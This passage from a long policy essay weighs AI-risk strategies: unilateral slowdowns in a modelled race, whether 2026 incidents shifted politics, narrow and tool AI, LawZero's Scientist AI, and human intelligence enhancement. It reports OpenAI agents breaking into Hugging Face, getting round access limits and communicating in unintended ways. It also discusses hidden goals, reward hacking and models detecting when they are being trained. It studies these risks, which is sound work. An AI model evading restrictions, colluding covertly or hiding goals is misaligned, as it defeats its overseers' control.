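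Some of Gan's assumptions may instead be too pessimistic. He assumes that a follower gains something valuable by overtaking the paused leader, even if it doesn't stay ahead. In his scenario, a follower that broke out at the start would pass the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the final level first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive. The model also leaves out repeated negotiations, which could make cooperation easier, and false alarms, which could make it harder.

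### Slowing down while a rival races

A country that can't get an agreement might still regulate its own companies, but Gan finds that this can raise global risk while a rival races. He tests a monthly limit on the danger AI development may create, and a rule that makes AI researchers use models from several months earlier. Counting only the leader's systems, the limit reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule on older models reduces it to 68%. When the follower's systems are included, the chance rises from 80% to 97% under the limit and to 87% under the rule on older models.

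This happens because both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its systems are most dangerous. The follower then has time to build equally capable systems with less safety research behind them. Other kinds of restraint do much better. The global risk falls to 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, and to 41% with a steady slowdown and more spending on safety. But if the leader pauses alone for more than 12 months, the follower overtakes it.

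These figures assume that the first country to reach the final level can end the danger from both countries' systems. If the follower's development continues to the end instead, the risk is 99% with or without the ceiling, so the ceiling no longer adds to it. The benefit of an agreement also depends on this assumption. A 24-month joint pause leaves a 7% risk if the winner can end the danger and a 79% risk if it can't. Gan's result is a good reason to check how a domestic rule would affect a race abroad, but it doesn't show that a country should never slow down alone.

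### Whether a disaster would change governments' minds

When told that a halt is impossible, supporters often reply that political will can change quickly after a visible disaster. There are precedents. The Cuban missile crisis nearly caused a nuclear war in October 1962, and within ten months the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a direct hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

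But the crisis produced quick agreement mainly on things that were already easy to check. The test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Both went on building nuclear weapons, and they didn't agree on limits for long-range missiles until 1972.

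The incidents of 2026 have so far had a similar but weaker effect. In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos model proved capable of carrying out cyberattacks. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, an executive order then followed in June that was meant to give the government more visibility into models before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but Trump still wanted no guardrails in September.

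In November a series of outages hit banks, airlines and government agencies. They disrupted more than 18,000 flights, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). Security experts thought the likely cause was companies rushing to fix software flaws that AI tools had found, and the top US intelligence official said the outages were not a coordinated attack. The White House dismissed its cyber director on 19 November, and Trump announced the joint guardrails a day later.

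In eight weeks, Trump went from rejecting guardrails to promising them. This is some evidence that political positions on AI can change fast, though nobody has shown that the outages caused the change. So far, the government has responded with a new official, more information about models and further talks with China, but it has not limited how capable AI may become.

None of these incidents is the kind of disaster supporters of a halt have in mind. The outages seem to have come from repairs, so people could reasonably conclude companies need to test their patches better. A worse incident might persuade more people to support a halt, but it could also make governments race harder. Frudd reports that Bessent told CNBC the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs "to continue at the frontier". A disaster makes a halt more likely only if governments blame AI development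 in general rather than a foreign rival or a careless company.

The disaster would also have to be bad enough to change policy but leave people able to respond, and nobody can count on such a disaster. Governments would then need ways to verify a halt, and secure devices for monitoring chips would not be ready in time unless somebody had started work on them years earlier.

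## Building narrow or non-agentic systems in place of general agents

Even a halt as strict as the one in MIRI's treaty would let developers build some kinds of AI for medicine and science. Many pessimists want developers to focus on limited systems like these, which may be safe to use even if nobody solves alignment. Focusing on them could also help without a treaty, because a company that can sell a useful limited system has less reason to build a dangerous one.

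### Three kinds of restriction

A developer can restrict an AI system's breadth, its pursuit of goals, or its autonomy. Restricting breadth produces narrow AI, while restricting goal pursuit produces tool AI, which may still have knowledge of every field. Restricting autonomy leaves the system's abilities unchanged but requires a person to approve each step.

| System | Breadth | Goal pursuit | Autonomy |
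|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | One task | None; it turns a chemical sequence into a predicted shape | None; people decide what to do with the result |
| Theorem prover | Mathematics | Searches through many steps for a proof of a given statement | Free within the search, but takes no action outside it |
| Chatbot | Almost every subject | Some, because training for users' approval can create implicit goals | Low; a person normally prompts each reply |
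| Coding agent with internet access | Wide | Works toward a result over many steps | High; it may run for hours without approval |

The theorem prover pursues a goal relentlessly, but this is fairly harmless because it can only write lines of mathematics. The coding agent has none of the three restrictions, and neither did the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI had tried to restrict those agents' access to the outside world. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls such opportunities to act "affordances". It describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, and wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. The Hugging Face incident suggests that limiting affordances alone is fragile, because an agent that still has a goal may look for a way around the limit.

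If a person must approve every step an agent takes and spends 30 seconds on each, an agent that takes 2,000 steps a day requires nearly 17 hours of checking. A reviewer with that workload would soon approve steps out of habit. The reviewer could also miss a harmful plan made up of steps that each look harmless.

### Services, combinations and provable bounds

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, disputed the assumption that very advanced AI has to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he pointed out that AI development consists of tasks such as gathering data, designing networks and testing the results. Developers could automate each task with a separate system that has a defined job and limited resources, and that stops when it delivers its result. These systems would help build better ones, so AI could speed up its own development without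 any single system rewriting itself.

Drexler called the end point "comprehensive AI services". Together, the services could do anything a general agent could, including developing new services as needed. For a new hospital, for example, one system might propose designs, others might estimate each design's cost and safety, and people would choose among the designs. Drexler argued that developers could prevent the systems from colluding by training them differently, limiting their communication and giving them no memory of earlier jobs.

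The Hugging Face agents found a way to communicate that OpenAI had not intended, which is a bad sign for this plan. But they were general agents working on the same test, so they shared a goal and had much to gain from exchanging information. A cost estimator and a design generator would have less reason to cooperate. Drexler's account has been only partly right as a forecast. Companies do sell thousands of specialised AI products, but many of these run on the same few general models, because training one large general model turned out to be a cheap way to provide many services.

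Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets out the rule that Sharpe favours, which is not to combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, takes AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence" rather than the usual "artificial general intelligence". He argues that people have some way to control a system that lacks even one of the three properties. A self-driving car is autonomous and skilled, but it can do little except drive. A system that gives brilliant advice on every subject but lacks autonomy still relies on somebody to act on that advice.

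Aguirre proposes several laws to support the rule:

- Governments would cap training at 10^27 operations, and cap the computing power that runs a system at 10^20 operations per second.
- Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. Executives could be personally liable.
- Developers could avoid the harshest liability by showing that a system lacked at least one of the properties.
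- Safety requirements would become stricter as a system acquired more of them.

Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than the upper limit in MIRI's treaty, so he relies much more on liability and on the kind of system that developers build. Restricting the kind of system is difficult because a chatbot already has two of the three properties, generality and intelligence, and software that lets it act unsupervised can supply the third, autonomy. A strict reading of the rule would also cover the more capable coding agents that companies already sell.

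ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and three colleagues, proposes a first phase that would prevent superintelligence for 20 years while governments built international institutions and scientists learned how to make powerful AI controllable. It would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems able to break out of their environment, and "unbounded" systems, meaning those whose developers cannot show in advance what capabilities they will have. It would also use licensing to keep general systems below superhuman ability.

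A system is unbounded if its developer can't justify, before running it, a claim about what it will be unable to do. The developer of a chess program can justify the claim that it will be unable to attack a server, because its code contains nothing that could do so. The developer of a large language model can't, because the model's abilities emerge during training and tests reveal only the abilities that testers manage to bring out. Applied literally, a rule against unbounded systems would exclude most current chatbots. A regulator could soften the rule by requiring proof only that a system lacks a few dangerous abilities, but nobody knows how to prove even that about a large neural network.

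### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio wants to build AI systems that are broad and intelligent but have no goals. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he attributes the goals of current systems to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing their own goals. Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and the finished system keeps acting as if rewards were still coming.

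His alternative, Scientist AI, estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The fullest description is by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It works as follows:

1. Software rewrites the training data to separate claims from facts. If a website says that a bridge is unsafe, the data records that this website made the claim on a certain date. Only things like direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter as facts.
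2. A neural network called the Predictor has to explain the records. "The bridge is unsafe" must be one of the explanations it considers for the claim, alongside others, such as the author being mistaken.
3. Training pushes the Predictor toward the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and all of the data. Inconsistent probabilities count as errors.
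4. For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer suggests possible explanations. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and how likely the answer would be if it were true, then averages the results.
5. Ordinary code decides whether to release the answer, after asking the Predictor how likely doing so is to cause harm.

Suppose the Predictor assigns a 70% probability to the website being careful. The website's claim has a 90% chance of being true if the website is careful and a 50% chance if it is not, so the overall probability that the claim is true is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%. A Predictor that answered 85% when asked directly would be inconsistent, and training would correct the inconsistency.

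The most important rule is that training must never favour a version of the Predictor because of what happened after people used its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this "consequence invariance". If developers rewarded a system whenever its forecasts came true, it might learn to make them come true, for example by announcing that a bank will fail and so starting a run on it. Scientist AI learns from a fixed set of data. The results of its forecasts can be added to the data for a later version like any other record, but developers can't use them to choose between versions.

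The code in the last step acts as a guardrail. It compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The limit is relative, so it permits more added risk when the situation is already dangerous. With a limit of a 10% increase in the odds, an answer could add only one in ten million to a one-in-a-million risk, but nearly a percentage point to a one-in-ten risk. Whoever sets the limit would also have to consider how many answers the system gives, since many small increases can add up.

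### What LawZero has built and tested

By late November 2026, LawZero had published a design and a mathematical safety case, but not a working Scientist AI. The design is also incomplete, because Bengio and colleagues state what the software that separates claims from facts must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

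*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that in July LawZero had about 40 staff and had not decided on a final product. Its immediate aim was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article from November, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio told CBS News that the organisation had switched to shorter-term goals because he now expected serious trouble sooner. One of these goals is to show that developers can train AI without the reward hacking that training now produces almost systematically.

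Money is less of an obstacle than it was. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate parts of the system at scale, and LawZero has since reported a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. LawZero may still need much more. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said at LawZero's launch in 2025 that a guardrail should be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. He hoped a demonstration would persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

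In another LawZero experiment, this time on existing models, researchers disturbed a language model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by blanking out part of the activity or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers have used the blanking method in training, a model might be able to recognise when it is being trained. This is a useful warning about tests of any AI system, but it is little evidence about whether Scientist AI will work.

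Potash (2026), an outside researcher, made a more direct comparison in *Latent Coherence*, testing whether seven current models already have the consistency that Scientist AI's training is supposed to produce. He gave them short records, such as a news source's history of accurate and inaccurate reports, and asked for probabilities in separate conversations so that no answer could influence another. He compared each direct answer with the one implied by the model's other answers, as in the bridge example.

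On 90 questions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was off by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. Other models did considerably worse. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. Models that reasoned for longer were no more consistent.

The best general models therefore have much of this consistency without LawZero's training, at least on short, tidy problems. But consistent answers can be wrong, and an agent that wanted to deceive people could do it consistently. Potash's test gave the models no reason to lie. The test does support one part of LawZero's plan. Within every model, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate, so a guardrail could use inconsistency as a warning without knowing the right answer.

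### Why tools tend to become agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like map software, which shows a driver the best route but doesn't steer the car. The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools like this would lose out to agents.

His first argument is economic. A program that only recommends trades has to wait for a person, while one that places trades itself can act within a fraction of a second, so a firm that insisted on human approval would lose money to one that didn't. The same competitive pressure exists in running warehouses or fixing software, though it acts more slowly.

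Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because choosing actions helps a system learn. Suppose a chemical becomes toxic at one of 1,000 possible doses, and a system has to find which. It may need hundreds of results if the doses are chosen at random, but only ten if it chooses each dose itself, because it can test the middle of the remaining range and halve the possibilities every time. A system can make similar choices about which data to learn from, which calculations to run and how long to think.

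The third route to agency is the simplest. Someone can ask a predictor which command would be most likely to complete a task, run that command, give the predictor the result, and ask again. A short program can repeat this indefinitely, so that the whole system pursues a goal even though the predictor only answers questions.

Researchers already build AI systems for science in this way. *An AI Scientist benchmark* (2026), from the British government research agency ARIA, describes Albert, a system that tries to discover the laws governing a set of experiments. One part of Albert uses laboratory tools to make observations, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a third chooses what to test next. Albert records everything it has done and repeats these steps until it judges that it has found all the laws.

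Scientist AI could also be turned into an agent. A user could have another program propose plans, use the Predictor to estimate each plan's chance of success, and carry out the best one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but their guarantee covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor, and they leave the safety of agents built on top of it to other work. LawZero is itself researching agentic versions.

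An agent made by running a predictor in a simple loop will usually do worse than a system that has learned by trial and error which plans to consider. With 50 possible actions at each of ten steps, there are nearly 10^17 plans, far too many to check one by one. But this only affects how good a converted agent would be, and the better the predictor, the less special training it would need.

The market has so far moved as Branwen expected. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported in 2025 that companies such as OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents, aiming to build virtual employees that could do almost any human job.

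### Keeping a tool from becoming an agent

Branwen's economic argument describes what companies do when they are free to choose. Governments often prohibit profitable products, and a law could require a licence to run a broad model in an unsupervised loop, or make the operator liable for what it did. If every competing firm had to obey the law, requiring human approval would not put any of them at a disadvantage. Foreign companies not bound by the law would still have an advantage, so it would work best alongside an international agreement.

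Rules against turning a broad tool into an agent by running it in a loop would be easier to enforce for models that stay on their developer's servers. The developer could look for long series of requests in which each contains the result of the last, though a customer could disguise the pattern. If anyone can download the model, they can run the loop on a private computer where nobody else will see it. A government that wanted to prevent this would therefore have to keep the developer from publishing the model and thieves from stealing it.

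Developers can also design non-agentic systems to be harder to turn into agents. The Predictor in Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions and returns only a probability, so it is less convenient to run in a loop than a chatbot that can write the next command itself. But another program can supply both the memory and the commands.

Restricting a system's breadth is much more robust than restricting its agency. Someone who puts a protein-structure predictor in a loop with a laboratory robot gets an automatic protein researcher, which still knows nothing about hacking or persuasion. It could not defeat efforts to switch it off, because it has no concept of them. Narrow systems are therefore the better choice if the main fear is that someone will turn a tool into an agent, even though a broad predictor would be more useful.

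Narrow, non-agentic systems can still be dangerous. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes what happened when the researchers changed a drug-discovery program to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would meet their threshold for toxicity, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules. The program had no goals beyond its scoring rule and no way to act, so all of the danger came from what a person might do with the list.

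### Whether a predictor can be dangerous without goals

A broad and very capable predictor could be misused in the same way on a larger scale. A terrorist could use it to find out which of several plans was most likely to work, even if every answer it gave was honest. Scientist AI's guardrail is supposed to withhold such answers, but anyone who controlled the system could remove the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say their argument does not cover deliberate misuse.

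A predictor can also influence events just by being believed. If it gives a bank a 5% chance of failing, depositors may stay calm and the bank will probably survive, whereas a 90% forecast may lead them to withdraw their money, and the bank will probably fail. Both forecasts could be accurate, so requiring truthful forecasts doesn't determine which one to give. Bengio and colleagues would let the surrounding code choose the safer forecast in such cases. This is sensible for banks, but people disagree about which outcome of an election or war is safer, and whoever wrote the code would have great influence.

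Even an honest predictor may be wrong. The safety case measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the evidence, which may differ from what happens. If the data contains too little information about a new kind of weapon, an honest guardrail could let its design through.

The remaining possibility is that the Predictor acquires goals by accident and hides them. According to the central theorem in *Safety from Honesty*, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. If all possible Predictors are grouped by the size of their errors in training, *R* is the highest share of dangerous ones in any group, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

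Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a serious catastrophe would require many false judgments that something is safe, all consistent with one another. They argue that *C* is small because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world. They don't measure either number in a real system.

The argument about *R* is most convincing if the false judgments would have to arise separately. If a catastrophe required 30 of them, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of occurring, the chance of all 30 would be 1 in 10^30. But a single hidden goal could produce all 30 at once, and the probability would then depend on how often such goals form. The theorem covers this case because *R* or *C* would be larger, but the bound may then no longer be reassuring. Avoiding rewards for real-world effects removes one known way of creating hidden goals. Someone who thinks that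 goals emerge whenever a system becomes good enough at solving hard problems will still want evidence from trained systems before accepting that *R* and *C* are small.

### Whether narrow systems could meet the demand

Bengio told TIME that people don't need agents to get the benefits of AI. The best example in his favour is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years, while AlphaFold's public database contains predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

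Specialised systems have also begun to design drugs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a fatal lung disease and then to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial was too small and short to show that the drug works, and larger trials take years. A drug designed by a general agent would need the same trials, so general systems may have less of an advantage in medicine than their abilities suggest.

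In competition mathematics, general language models have overtaken specialised systems. In 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and one solution took the systems three days. In 2025 general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, within the time limit for human contestants. AlphaProof had also relied on a general language model, which its developers used to translate its training problems. A ban on general models could therefore slow the development of some narrow systems.

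General systems are also starting to do whole research projects. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that takes an idea to a finished paper on its own, and reports that one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of a major AI conference in 2025. Workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, so this falls well short of an important discovery. But the system does work that narrow tools leave to people. Someone who uses AlphaFold still has to think of the question, plan the experiments and write up the results.

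Many scientists find that division of labour acceptable. It is much less attractive to companies that want to automate office work, where much of the value comes from not having to pay a person to supervise. A better protein predictor can't answer customers or maintain a company's software, so success in medicine would do little to reduce demand for agents that can. But that success could make restrictions on those agents easier to pass, because politicians could tell voters that AI would still help find cures.

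## Making humans more intelligent before building superintelligence

Narrow AI could keep science advancing during a halt, but it would not solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use the halt to produce people intelligent enough to solve it. Human intelligence enhancement is the use of genetic, neurological or computational methods to raise cognitive ability. These methods range from choosing among embryos to running a copy of a brain on a computer.

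### The argument for abler researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares make their case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Alignment is probably solvable, but people today are nowhere near solving it and can't reliably tell whether a proposed solution would work.
2. An AI system able to solve it would be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.
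3. People somewhat abler than anyone now alive might solve it, and they would start with ordinary human motives.
4. So governments should first stop the race to superintelligence. Scientists should then enhance human intelligence, and many enhanced researchers should spend years or decades on alignment.

Enhanced people would need good judgment as much as inventiveness to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could in principle have noticed that they didn't know how to turn lead into gold, but reliably fooled themselves. Einstein, by contrast, worked out general relativity by thinking hard about a small amount of evidence. Researchers one or two steps beyond him might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they won't. That skill is vital if humanity gets only one critical attempt, because researchers who relied on an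 experiment to reveal their overconfidence would find out too late.

Within the normal range, intelligence doesn't seem to bring this kind of self-knowledge. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich asked people how prone they and others were to common errors of reasoning. People tended to think others were more prone than they were, and those with higher cognitive ability were, if anything, worse at seeing their own bias. Einstein spent about thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. People more intelligent than Einstein might be different, but there are none to study.

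Yudkowsky and Soares are very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they don't want humanity to rely on it alone. But they think it deserves much more money than it gets, partly because enhanced people could help even if they failed at alignment. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that such people might design better treaties, or speed up medicine so much that fewer people would want to gamble on superintelligence.

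### Embryo selection

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, the laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score for intelligence, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. Parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

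Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could achieve. Compared with choosing an embryo at random, the expected gain in IQ is:

gain = *E*(*n*) × *σ* × *r*

Here *E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, *σ* is the standard deviation of genetic potential for IQ among sibling embryos, and *r* is how closely the score tracks that potential. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) puts *σ* at 7 to 11 points and notes that Shulman and Bostrom cautiously used 7.5.

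The best of ten draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With ten embryos and perfect prediction, the gain is therefore 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or about 11.5 points. With an accuracy of 0.5, it is about 5.8 points.

Real scores are much less accurate than they first appear. Among unrelated people, a score can predict IQ partly by picking up differences in family background. Embryos from the same parents share a background, so only comparisons between siblings show what selection could achieve. In an example from UC Davis, a score for years of schooling explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings.

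If a score's direct genetic effects explain a share *R*² of the variation in IQ, its predictions for sibling embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × √(*R*²/2) points, because siblings have about half the genetic variance of the whole population. Dividing this by 7.5 gives the accuracy in Shulman and Bostrom's formula, *r* = √(2*R*²).

The geneticist Sasha Gusev writes in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that an academic score explains 4.9% of the variation in IQ, and that any score of its type could explain at most 14%. These correspond to accuracies of 0.31 and 0.53. The developers of a newer commercial score report about 20%, an accuracy of 0.63, after correcting for the unreliability of short IQ tests. Without that correction, the figure is about 13%, just under Gusev's maximum. The developers keep the score's details secret, so outsiders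 can't fully check either figure.

| Embryos | Academic score (0.31) | Gusev's ceiling (0.53) | Commercial score (0.63) | Perfect prediction (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

Ten embryos would be a good result for most patients. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern Branwen puts the typical number at about five, and some of those don't survive freezing, fail to implant or miscarry. Selecting from ten embryos with the best polygenic score available in 2016 would in theory gain about 3 IQ points, but when Branwen modelled the losses real patients face, the gain fell below 1 point. Returns diminish rapidly with more embryos, and even a thousand would give only about twice the gain from ten.

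A gain of 7 points would make exceptional ability more common, but it would not produce anyone beyond Einstein. If IQ follows a normal distribution, about 3 people in 100,000 score above 160. Among children whose average had risen by 7.3 points, about 22 in 100,000 would. That could be very useful to a field as small as alignment research, but it falls short of what Yudkowsky and Soares ask for.

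EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* (2026) reports that the company Herasight already sells parents a test that it claims predicts an embryo's IQ, and has screened hundreds of embryos. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine and other professional bodies consider polygenic screening not ready for clinical use. Live Science (2026) reports that Britain, Germany and France prohibit it, but that the bans have loopholes. For example, British patients have obtained their embryos' genetic data from clinics and sent it to American companies.

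### Iterated selection and germline editing

Iterated embryo selection would repeat the process many times before anyone became pregnant. Carl Shulman first described the current version in 2009, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. It has four steps:

1. Scientists read the DNA of a group of embryos and choose those with the highest scores.
2. They take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which Shulman and Bostrom thought might take six months or less.
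3. They combine these to make new embryos.
4. They repeat the cycle until the gains are large enough, then transfer an embryo to a womb.

At 7 points a round, ten rounds would add 70 points in five years if the gains accumulated. In practice the gains would shrink, because selection uses up the genetic variation it works on. The genetic score would also become less reliable as its markers separated from the variants that affect intelligence. IQ means little at that level, since it ranks people against a population, and fewer than one person in 70 billion should score above 200.

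The main obstacle is making healthy human eggs and sperm from other cells. Japanese researchers produced mouse pups from laboratory-made eggs years ago. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported putting the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and making the eggs discard about half of the added chromosomes. About 9% of the fertilised eggs developed for around six days, and all of these had abnormal chromosomes. The team expected clinical trials to be at least a decade away. The method also uses up a donated egg for every egg it makes, so it wouldn't supply the large numbers that iterated selection needs.

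Branwen guesses that if the technique did work, the first optimised embryos would cost $1 million to $100 million. Few parents could afford their own, so many families might have to share a line of embryos that they were barely related to. Shulman and Bostrom warn that breeding from a small group would cause inbreeding, and that avoiding this would require either many donors or using some of the selection to remove harmful genes.

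A simpler use of laboratory-made eggs would be to create hundreds of embryos for a single round of selection. Jonathan Anomaly, a philosopher who works for Herasight, considers laboratory-made eggs and sperm a priority for this reason, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. Cloning an exceptional person wouldn't require knowing which genes matter, but Branwen notes that it couldn't produce anyone more able than the donor, and many countries forbid it.

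Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the resulting child can pass on the changes. It could in principle add any useful variant, including ones that neither parent has, but each variant has a very small effect. If every successful edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 30 points would take 150 edits. If each edit had a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, the child would face a 14% risk. Polygenic scores also often identify a variant that has no effect itself but is near one that does. If half of the edits targeted such variants, scientists would need 300 edits for the same gain, and the risk would rise to 26%.

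Three children in China are the only people publicly confirmed to have been born from gene-edited embryos. The scientist He Jiankui edited the embryos to resist HIV, announced the first births in 2018, and went to prison. Interest has since revived, and in 2025 a company called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether germline editing can be made safe. The same year, three bodies representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. In the United States, Congress has for years barred the drug regulator from considering trials that edit embryos.

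### Enhancing adults and copying brains

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. The reading list on the book's website includes a 2023 analysis by Denecke and Korpan, which argues that editing adults' brain cells might make them significantly more intelligent. The editing tools would have to reach a large share of the brain's 86 billion neurons and make many changes in each. Many of the relevant genetic variants probably act while the brain is growing, so changing them in adults might achieve little.

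Doctors have done much simpler edits. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor designed for his rare mutation. The treatment corrected a single error in liver cells, which absorb the editor's delivery particles much more readily than neurons do.

Brain-computer interfaces record or stimulate the activity of neurons. By September 2025, Elon Musk's company Neuralink had implanted its device in 12 people with severe paralysis, who use it to control computers. Other researchers have decoded words from the brain signals of a man who could no longer speak clearly, with about 97% accuracy. These are medical advances, but nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person better at reasoning. A faster connection to a computer might not help researchers much, because they spend more time thinking than typing. If the attached computer did the difficult thinking,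 it would be an advanced AI system and would need aligning like any other.

Whole brain emulation would scan a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram is also only a start. Scientists have had one for a roundworm with 302 neurons since 1986 and still can't reproduce everything the worm does.

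An emulated researcher could work much faster than a biological one and make copies of itself. These abilities are attractive for alignment research, but they remove many of the natural limits that make enhanced humans seem safe. Someone could edit an emulation's mind, or a group of copies could gain great power before anyone else understood what they were doing. AI developers might also learn from partial success at emulation how to build brain-like systems without the original person's motives.

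### How long the halt would have to last

A child born in 2028 will be 25 in 2053. If enhanced researchers then needed 20 years to solve alignment, the halt would have to last until 2073. In Plan A, development is due to restart in 2040, when that child would be 12. The later dates below assume, optimistically, that the technique becomes usable in 2036, and that iterated selection takes five years.

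| Route | Most relevant result so far | Earliest 25-year-old researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | A claimed 7 points from ten embryos | 2053 |
| Selection among hundreds of laboratory-made embryos | Healthy mice; no usable human embryos | 2062 |
| Germline editing | Three children with one edited gene | 2062 |
| Iterated selection | No complete round in humans | 2067 |
| Editing in adults | Correction of one mutation in liver cells | Unknown |
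| Brain-computer interfaces | Restored speech and computer control | Unknown |
| Whole brain emulation | Wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain | Unknown |

Some people do important mathematics before they are 25, which could save a few years. But a cautious programme would take longer than the table shows. Nobody would know whether large genetic changes had worked as intended until the first children were old enough to test, perhaps at ten. If scientists waited for those results before trying anything more ambitious, the next group would be ready a decade after the first.

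Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement is too slow to save anyone from a system built in 2028 or 2032. They don't think enhanced researchers could win a race against AI companies, so they want to shut the companies down first. They say people who dislike enhancement can still support the shutdown, and argue later about whether to subsidise enhancement or make it illegal. But the plan depends on a halt lasting for decades, and if there is a steady risk of failure each year, a halt is less likely to survive the longer it has to last. Methods for enhancing adults would need less time if they worked, but they have the least evidence.

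### The reversal test

Enhancement might also make the danger worse, because more intelligent people could build superintelligence sooner, and some of them might want to. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence enhancement and blogs as tsvibt, addresses this worry in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He starts with what he calls a three-line proof, though he admits that it isn't really one. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and that it is implausible that the present level of intelligence is the safest, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

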